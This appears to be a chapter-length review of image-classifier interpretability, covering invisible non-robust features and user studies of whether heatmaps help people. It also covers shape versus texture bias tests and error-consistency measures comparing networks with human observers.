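An invented example shows how such a feature can be both reliable and invisible. The pictures are 100 × 100 grey pixels, with brightness measured from the average on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Each pixel position is randomly assigned a sign, +1 or −1, which stays the same for every picture. In tank pictures, each pixel is shifted by 0.005 in the direction of its sign, and in all other pictures by 0.005 the opposite way. This shift is about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently by about 0.1, or 20 times the shift. Nobody could see the pattern, but a network can multiply each pixel by its sign and add up the 10,000 results. The shifts then add up to 50 for a tank and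 −50 otherwise, while the random variation grows only to about 10. Such a network would make roughly one mistake in 3.5 million pictures, but an opponent could still reverse its answer by changing every pixel by 0.01.

None of the methods for explaining networks would help a person much here. A gradient map has the same value everywhere, and the strongest natural examples look like any other photographs. Feature visualisation without a regulariser would reproduce the pattern exactly, but the result would look like television static. A regulariser that blurs the picture would erase most of the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanation methods that favour natural-looking results hide features that are meaningful to the network. A person could describe the pattern in numbers and write a program to detect it, but could not learn to see it in new photographs.

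#### Are the invisible features real?

Goh (2019), one of several researchers who replied to Ilyas and colleagues that year, argued in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations also carry faint traces of visible features. In the version with random labels, accuracy was 88 per cent, and Goh attributed at least 23.5 points of it to these traces. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that this can happen. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label, and the alteration raises their average agreement to 0.1, which a network can learn from. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the agreement starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9. The visible feature still indicates the wrong answer, so it can't explain why networks trained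 with fixed wrong labels beat chance.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, suggested that a feature could count as non-robust because it combines something visible and useful with something fragile and useless. Altering a picture would then flip only the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues answer that a network trained on pictures altered this way would connect the visible part with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary pictures, which did not happen.

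In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. New networks trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary pictures, so these alterations are adversarial bugs, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether non-robust features are useful. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just the labels of one data set.

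*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), the reply that matters most for explanation, proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and not to meaningless patterns. A change too small for a person to notice could disturb a response to whiskers. The feature would be fragile but still explainable, since a person can recognise whiskers in a good enough picture of what the unit responds to. Ilyas and colleagues' accuracy figures can't show how many non-robust features respond to recognisable parts and how many to meaningless patterns, because a network can learn from either.

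## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation closes the understanding gap only if people who see it can then predict what the network will do or tell when it is wrong. Even a faithful heatmap or a correctly named feature may not help them do this, so testing an explanation requires an experiment with people.

### Designing the test

Participants need a task with a right answer. Three are common:

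- **Predict the network.** Participants study some pictures with the network's answers, then say what it will answer for new ones.
- **Spot its errors.** Participants see a picture with the network's label and decide whether the label is correct. A doctor who can accept or overrule a diagnostic program does much the same.
- **Choose the better network.** Participants compare networks, at least one of which the experimenter knows to be defective. When Adebayo and colleagues asked people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier with a planted cue, they were testing something close to this.

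Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone who has worked out that a network uses snow to distinguish wolves from huskies can predict its answers perfectly, but can't spot its errors without being able to tell the two animals apart.

A control group should see the same pictures and answers without explanations, because people also learn from the pictures alone. The husky and wolf study had no such group. A useful third group would see sham maps, which mark whatever stands out in a picture without using the network. If sham maps help as much as real ones, the benefit probably comes from looking more carefully. Each participant should belong to only one group, since people who see the pictures twice may improve through practice.

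The test pictures must be new, or participants can answer from memory. In a prediction task, the experimenter should also withhold the explanations during the test. Otherwise participants could get perfect scores with a useless program that tinted pictures red when the network labelled them "wolf" and blue when it labelled them "husky".

Prior knowledge is another problem. If a network is right 90 per cent of the time, a participant can predict 90 per cent of its answers just by naming the animal. Researchers can remove this advantage by choosing pictures so that the network is wrong on half of them.

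### How many answers are enough

Suppose people predict the network's answer correctly in 60 of 100 trials without heatmaps and 66 of 100 with them. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, either way, so it runs from −7 to +19. The maps might help a great deal or do some harm, so the experiment hasn't settled whether they help.

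With 500 trials in each group, the same difference would have an interval of about ±6 points, which would only just exclude zero. An experimenter needs about 1,000 trials per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points.

This calculation treats every answer as independent. But if the 100 answers in each group come from five people who judge 20 pictures each, one unusually good participant can shift the group's result. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person would multiply the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 and widen the interval to about ±23 points. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than showing each person more pictures.

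### Why ratings don't answer the question

It is easier to ask people whether an explanation seems clear or makes them trust the network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, did this with 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. The students rated gradient maps from three types of network from 1 to 5. One type had ordinary training, another was trained on pictures altered to fool it, and the third combined that training with a step that blurs the feature maps. The ratings in the table cover small photographs from CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing. The accuracy is for unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures.

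| Network | Explanation is sufficient | I trust the classification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Trained on altered pictures | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Trained on altered pictures, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

The students gave the most trust to networks that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. The pattern was the same for the clothing pictures. These networks cope much better with altered pictures, but the students couldn't have seen that in the maps. Their comments suggest that they liked maps that had little noise and matched the object. They were judging how sensible a map looked, and didn't have to use one to predict an answer or find an error.

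*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) also measured only opinion. Its program finds the five feature maps that contributed most to a VGG16 decision. GPT-4o looks at the pictures that best represent each map, names the map, and then writes an explanation. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, GPT-4o named one map "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". The map had responded to the French fries, and GPT-4o explained that fries often accompany cheeseburgers and so supported the prediction.

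That sounds reasonable, but it could be wrong. Covering the fries and running the network again would be a better check than asking people whether they agree. The researchers asked 21 volunteers to judge the explanations for eight pictures, with no comparison group. The volunteers agreed that the explanation was useful for understanding the prediction in 65 per cent of the answers about single concepts, and that the summary was helpful in 75 per cent of the answers about the final summaries. The results may help the developers improve the wording, but they don't show that anyone understood VGG16 better.

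### Predicting a network's answers: huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested prediction with most of these precautions in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online. After screening, each of the three tasks had eight groups of about 30 people. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without seeing any maps. They did this three times and could look back at the examples, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

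One task used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background. Another used a network that sorted leaves with similar outlines into two plant families. The last used a ResNet50's answers for kit foxes and red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong.

The table gives the share of answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a result significantly better than the result with no map.

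| Map shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Sham map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient × pixel value | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion map | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

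Grad-CAM improved predictions by 21 points in the husky task, which is strong evidence that people can learn something about a network from a heatmap. It had no significant effect in the leaf task, and no method helped in the fox task. Colin and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was the most useful method overall because it helped significantly in two tasks. However, the better methods' results in the leaf task are too close to rank them.

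They also suggest, less convincingly, that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the sham maps lowered scores in the husky task. Each group gave about 630 answers, so a difference of 3 points has a margin of error of at least 5 points. In the leaf task, the group with sham maps did slightly better than the group without maps.

Their measure of usefulness is the accuracy with explanations divided by the accuracy without. For Grad-CAM and the huskies it is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. The imaginary experiment with 60 and 66 correct answers would give 1.10, which someone who didn't see the interval could read as a 10 per cent improvement.

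### Spotting errors: heatmaps against similar examples

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with a much simpler explanation, which showed the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network represents as most similar to the new picture. The 320 lay participants saw a picture, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Every group except the control group also saw one kind of explanation, and each group had at least 30 people.

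Besides Grad-CAM, they tested extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible. Their sham map came from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
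| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown the similar pictures did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the sham map. On dog breeds, both the similar pictures and extremal perturbation made people do significantly worse than the control group. Only a third of the labels in the full set of pictures were right, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any group scored on dog breeds.

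The researchers had chosen this mixture to include many errors, half of them on pictures altered to fool the network. When they left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, heatmaps appeared more helpful. On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and those with the best heatmap 88.8 per cent. But the sham map also improved accuracy, so a map can evidently help somewhat without containing information about the classifier.

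The mix of right and wrong labels matters because Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations other than the sham map tended to make people accept more labels. Suppose a heatmap raises people's acceptance rate by 5 percentage points for both right and wrong labels. If 80 per cent of the labels are right, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. If only a third are right, it falls by 1.7 points. In neither case have people become better at telling right labels from wrong ones. A study of error-spotting should therefore report results for right and wrong labels separately.

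### Confidence in wrong answers

The altered dog photographs give the clearest evidence that explanations can cause false confidence. The network had mislabelled all of them, and people who saw only its confidence were the best at noticing the errors. People who also saw a heatmap or similar pictures tended to agree with the wrong label more often, and because the study had a control group, the explanations probably caused this. The heatmaps often covered a large part of the dog, which would suit almost any breed. The similar pictures often showed a breed that a lay person couldn't distinguish from the true one, such as a mountain dog beside a Gordon setter.

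*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied belief in wrong answers on a larger scale, with 950 participants in 19 experiments. Besides Grad-CAM, it tested three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the picture and can display that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with typical patches from the training set, called prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. Participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

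| Pictures and explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations were poor at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed incorrect predictions almost as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in incorrect predictions, but their experiment can't establish that because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge by, because the researchers had hidden the class names to keep participants from using their own knowledge.

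In a harder version, people saw four possible classes for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct class. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network's answer was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They may have picked the class with the most convincing map, which works well only when the network is right.

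Participants also misjudged their own understanding, rating it 3.8 out of 5 after the task but 3.5 after seeing their scores. They still valued explanations highly. To give them up, they wanted a network that was more accurate by 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and by 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as driving.

The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are open to other objections. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, and Kim and colleagues let participants make only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues argue that simplifying an explanation for a test makes the comparison unfair, because complexity is part of what the test should measure. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, so participants don't follow the process the network uses.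 It also describes fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, such as similarity, as unreliable. These objections don't affect the results for Grad-CAM.

### Where explanations helped

Explanations helped most when they drew attention to a difference that people could then see for themselves. In the husky task, the map highlighted the background, and people can easily tell snow from grass. On ImageNet, showing similar training pictures worked in much the same way. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the pictures of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

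Foxes and dog breeds are harder, because a bright patch on an ear doesn't show which property of the ear mattered. Colin and colleagues tested this idea by applying a program that estimates how alike two image regions look to people to the areas the heatmaps marked in each class. The more alike those areas were, the less the maps helped, and for the foxes they were very alike whichever method made the map. Faithfulness scores from the deletion test did not predict which maps would help.

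The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The husky network followed one simple rule, while the fox classifier may not follow any rule short enough for a person to learn from 15 examples. A better test would change how similar the classes look and keep everything else the same. Meanwhile, an engineer can reasonably expect a heatmap to help people notice a proxy feature like snow, but to help much less when the cue is a subtle difference in shape.

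### Sketches instead of heatmaps

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) tried to show people what to look for as well as where. Their program explains a facial expression classifier by drawing the face in 24 strokes, concentrating on cues such as a raised eyebrow. It adjusts the strokes until CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions, rates the drawing as similar to both the photograph and the predicted label.

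In the test, 176 lay people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then chose one of six expressions. At 33 milliseconds, they matched the classifier's label more often with a sketch than with the original photograph, but with more time they did better with the photograph. They did worst with heatmaps, but in this comparison the heatmaps appeared without the photograph beneath them, and a coloured blob alone shows little of a face.

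The test shows that people can read the sketches quickly, but it doesn't show that they understand the classifier, because the program uses the predicted label to make the drawing. If the classifier predicts "happy", the program steers the drawing towards a happy face, whatever led to that prediction. A standard smiley face would probably do very well on the same test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether sketches help people find the classifier's errors. They also applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, but only interviewed ten lay people about what they saw and thought, so the claim that sketches support diagnosis rests on opinion.

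### Would experts do better?

Experts might gain more from a heatmap than lay people do. A dermatologist who sees a bright patch at the edge of a mole already knows which irregularities matter there. But someone who can diagnose the mole without help has less to gain.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps judged 102 of 150 labels correctly (68.0 per cent), and the six who saw similar pictures judged 138 of 180 correctly (76.7 per cent). Even if all the answers are independent, the 8.7-point difference has a 95 per cent interval of about ±9.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance, although Nguyen and colleagues call the similar pictures significantly more useful. The test also had no group of experts without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped.

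These researchers knew how the explanations worked but had no special knowledge of the animals and objects in the pictures. Doctors usually know the subject but not how the explanations work, so the results don't carry over to hospitals. A test with dermatologists would need one group that sees only a program's diagnosis and confidence, and another that also sees an explanation. It would also need enough wrong diagnoses to show whether explanations help doctors catch them. If 20 doctors in each group judged 200 cases and the program was wrong in 5 per cent of them, each group would give only 200 answers about errors. Even if those answers were independent, a rise from 60 to 66 per cent in the errors caught would have a margin of error of about ±9 points.

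## Measuring how a network's vision differs from a person's

Experimenters can measure how the evidence a network uses differs from the evidence people use by showing both the same pictures and comparing their answers. They don't need to explain how the network works to do this. Some experiments alter the pictures to find out which cues, such as outline, surface pattern or colour, the network and people each depend on. Others check whether the network and people fail on the same pictures. Both kinds of experiment can reveal differences between equally accurate observers, but neither explains a particular decision.

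### A cat with elephant skin

Researchers had commonly assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this against the idea that the networks mainly use texture. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. They defined texture as a region with the same statistics everywhere, such as elephant skin. A photograph filled with bottles also counts as a texture, although each bottle has a shape.

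They began with pictures that contained little or no texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on drawings that showed only edges. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because such pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made cue-conflict pictures, which look more like photographs but have the shape of one class and the texture of another:

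1. They took 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They used only pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly.
2. A style-transfer program repainted objects with the surface statistics of textures, which gave 1,280 pictures.
3. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing. They then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer.
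4. The networks classified the same pictures, and a program converted their 1,000 ImageNet classes into the 16 categories.

The score ignores every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network names 22 of 100 pictures by shape, 66 by texture and 12 by neither, its shape bias is 22 / 88 = 25 per cent. These were the results:

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
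|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64 per cent, and none of its top three classes was a kind of cat.

ImageNet may encourage networks to prefer texture to shape. A version of BagNet that used only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and ignored how they were arranged, had the right class in its top five for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. If small patches are often enough to identify the class, training puts little pressure on a network to learn outlines. Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81 per cent, so the network's design doesn't fix the preference.

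### Three faults in the test

The cue-conflict test became the standard way to compare the cues that networks and people use. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in it:

- The "texture" includes more than texture. When the program paints a boat with a texture made of chairs, it also copies colours and pieces of the chairs' contours.
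- The texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from every position therefore receives more evidence for the texture class.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure.

The second fault could explain why networks gave so many texture answers, but it doesn't fully explain why they differed from people, who saw the same painted backgrounds and still answered by shape. The third fault affects only the human results, and the original experiment can't show how much.

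Burgert and colleagues also object that preferring one of two conflicting cues doesn't imply depending on it. Someone who can recognise a cat by either its outline or its fur has to choose when the two indicate different animals. In an ordinary photograph, that person could still recognise the cat if either cue were removed.

### Removing one cue at a time

They therefore measured dependence by weakening one cue and recording how much accuracy remained. They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

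- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from a list of written category names, which avoids the problem with the icons, or clicked "not clear". A network counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50 per cent.

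The score is the accuracy on the altered pictures divided by the accuracy on the originals. An observer whose accuracy falls from 95 to 76 per cent scores 0.8.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
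| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

(The paper also labels some of these figures as plain accuracy. Every observer in the table got at least 92 per cent of the original pictures right, so the two readings differ by 8 points at most.)

The standard ResNet50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy on images with reduced texture but only 28 per cent on images with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

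The comparison between those two figures is weaker than it looks because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. Some of the difference between 80 and 28 per cent may therefore come from how much of each cue the alterations removed. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and the texture measure can't detect them because the researchers capped it at the original picture's value. However, they report similar patterns with a Gaussian blur, which left about 35 per cent of the texture but also damaged the shape more.

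The rule for counting answers also affects the scores. If the network's most probable category counts as its answer, ConvNeXtV2 scores 75 per cent with disrupted local shape, almost the same as people, while the standard ResNet50 rises only to 36 per cent. Burgert and colleagues describe the results under the two rules as nearly identical. This is true of the order of the cues, but the stricter rule accounts for most of the apparent gap between ConvNeXtV2 and people.

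Another limitation is that they picked most of the photographs because a ResNet50 classified them with especially high confidence. Photographs that are harder for a network to classify might show a different balance of cues.

#### What survives of the texture claim

Comparing people and networks on the same alteration avoids the problem that some alterations are stronger than others. With reduced texture, the standard ResNet50 lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy and people lost about 2 per cent, so this network depended more on fine surface detail than people do. It also lost more accuracy than people did when the researchers altered any of the other cues.

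The results don't support the claim that every convolutional network has this weakness. When local shape was disrupted, a more modern training procedure raised ResNet50's score from 28 to 62 per cent. Architecture may still matter, because two other convolutional designs, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, scored only 24 and 22 per cent despite modern training. Size alone can't explain these low scores, because although MobileNetV3 is small, the EfficientNet in the test had slightly more weights than ConvNeXtV2.

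The dispute is partly about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. A picture full of bottles is a texture in the cue-conflict experiment, while Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of each bottle as local shape. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that standard convolutional networks depend on small-scale detail that people can more easily do without.

People also did very well when the photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled. Evidently they don't always need an object's overall shape, though they may prefer it when cues conflict.

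Removing one cue at a time can miss redundant evidence, just as an occlusion map can miss the tank's tracks and barrel, so Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues together. Networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

#### Different pictures, different cues

These results come from photographs of everyday objects, and networks trained on other kinds of pictures can use other cues. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on medical pictures, it generally depended more on colour, except with chest X-rays, which have none. On aerial and satellite pictures it depended more on texture, probably because classes such as farmland and housing look like repeating patterns from above.

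Results also differ between classes within one collection. For 88 per cent of ImageNet classes, recognition worsened more when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn and stone wall, which a person might also recognise from a small patch. An engineer with a network for X-rays or satellite pictures would therefore have to repeat the test on those pictures.

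### Cues that people can't recognise

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the cue-conflict test is unreliable but don't accept cue suppression as the answer. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in cue-conflict pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, people's agreement with each other was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. This weakens the human side of the original comparison, because if people often can't tell what the texture is, their shape answers don't necessarily show a preference.

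They also object to the score itself. A network that names 8 per cent of pictures by shape and 2 per cent by texture has a shape bias of 80 per cent, the same as one that names 80 per cent by shape and 20 per cent by texture. Yet the first network hardly recognises either cue. A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising texture, without becoming any better at recognising shape.

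The set of permitted answers can change the score too. Suppose a network ranks rabbit as the most probable class for a picture and cat as the second. If the test includes cats but not rabbits, it records "cat". With all ImageNet classes allowed, the convolutional networks in the study classified an average of 4 per cent of the cue-conflict pictures by shape and 21 per cent by texture. With restricted classes, the averages were 20 and 30 per cent. Shape bias calculated from these averages rises from 4 / 25 = 16 per cent with all classes to 20 / 50 = 40 per cent with restricted classes, for the same networks and pictures.

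Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry. Each class has 300 pictures. Human agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The test gives separate scores for the two cues, based on how high the correct class ranks among all the network's classes:

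score = average of (1 / rank of the correct class).

If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth for three pictures, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. A network that uses both cues poorly now gets two low scores instead of a misleading ratio. But the shape and texture scores come from different classes, so a difference between them may partly reflect how well the network recognises hourglasses and strawberries.

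They criticise Burgert and colleagues' cue suppression for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for still relying on a ratio. The first criticism fits the evidence that the filter leaves about half the texture in place. The second is less convincing, because dividing by the original accuracy scores each cue separately rather than comparing shape with texture.

### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

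Two observers who use the same broad cues may still find different pictures difficult. Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and two colleagues proposed in 2020, measures whether two observers get the same pictures wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict. It uses Cohen's κ (kappa), an older measure of agreement.

Suppose a person and a network each classify 100 pictures and each get 80 right:

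| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 68 | 12 |
| Person wrong | 12 | 8 |

They agree on 76 pictures, 68 that both get right and 8 that both get wrong. Much of this agreement would occur by chance. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, which makes 68 per cent. In general, for accuracies p and q,

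expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the example, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. A value of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means they agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give κ a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of pictures on which one would have to copy the other, while answering independently on the rest, to produce the same agreement. Copying on 25 per cent of pictures and agreeing by chance on 68 per cent of the others gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, the agreement in the example.

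This measure considers only whether an answer is right. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and the network mistakes it for an oven, κ counts that as agreement. It also doesn't show which evidence either used. A person and a network might fail on the same dark photographs for different reasons.

#### Different accuracies limit the score

A network that is much more accurate than people can't have a high κ with them, because it makes too few errors. Suppose a person gets 80 per cent of pictures right and a network gets 95 per cent right, and the person also gets wrong every picture the network gets wrong. They are both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the pictures, and the agreement expected by chance is (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.77. So κ is (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.35, even though the network fails only on pictures that the person also fails on. If the network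 were perfect, κ would be 0 whatever the person's accuracy.

κ also becomes unstable when accuracy is near 100 per cent. If two observers are both 99 per cent accurate on 400 pictures, each makes only four errors. If they share no errors, κ is about −0.01. One shared error raises it to 0.24, and two raise it to 0.49. A single ambiguous photograph can therefore change the conclusion. The same problem occurs when the pictures are so difficult that almost every answer is wrong.

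#### How many pictures are enough

Researchers often reported κ without any measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. Their program draws a new set of pictures at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. It repeats this many times and takes the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results.

In their simulations, with a true κ of 0.5, this range was at least about 0.2 wide, even with 400 pictures. That is roughly as large as the difference between people and networks in a large 2021 comparison. They recommend collecting at least 1,000 answers from each observer, with accuracy around 75 per cent and no higher than 90 per cent.

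They then reanalysed the 2021 comparison, which covered 52 networks and 17 kinds of distortion. The reanalysis supported the main conclusion that people agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people. But each network's range overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the published differences between networks could be due to chance. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, had the same problem. CLIP's vision transformer came first for error consistency, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second.

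### The human ceiling

People don't all fail on the same pictures, so a κ of 1 is too much to expect from a network. The human ceiling is the κ that people typically reach with one another. If that is 0.50 and a network has a κ of 0.30 with people, the network reaches 60 per cent of the ceiling.

This comparison can be unfair. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have similar accuracies, while a person and a network may not. Two people can therefore reach a higher κ than a person and a network, and a difference in accuracy may explain part of the gap between a network and the ceiling.

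#### LAION-C: unfamiliar distortions

Earlier comparisons mostly used blur, noise and similar distortions, which networks trained on web images have probably seen many times. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third changes its brightness in a checkerboard pattern.

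They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers. The best networks did about as well as the best people on three of the distortions and much better on the other three. People had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, far longer than in the cue-conflict test, so a lack of viewing time alone doesn't explain the networks' success.

Error consistency (κ) between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks in the 2021 comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more like people. They suggest that the networks use many kinds of evidence, probably including the background. The low κ values are weak evidence for this, though it may be right. κ has to be low where networks are much more accurate than people, and each person gave an average of 600 answers spread over six distortions and five levels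 of difficulty, which leaves few answers for each combination.

#### Matching the difficulty for people

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, returned to the 2021 data to compare networks at different levels of difficulty. A given setting for blur can't be compared directly with a setting for contrast, so they measured each distortion by its effect on human accuracy:

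difficulty score = (average logit with distortion − average logit without) / standard deviation without.

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose a distortion lowers human accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent. The logit falls from 2.94 to 1.39, and dividing this change by a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a score of −3.1. A more negative score means a harder distortion.

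The researchers excluded distortions so strong that people were guessing, and sorted most of the rest into mild and severe. Besides κ, they measured how often two observers gave the same label when both were wrong. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the corresponding value for pairs of people.

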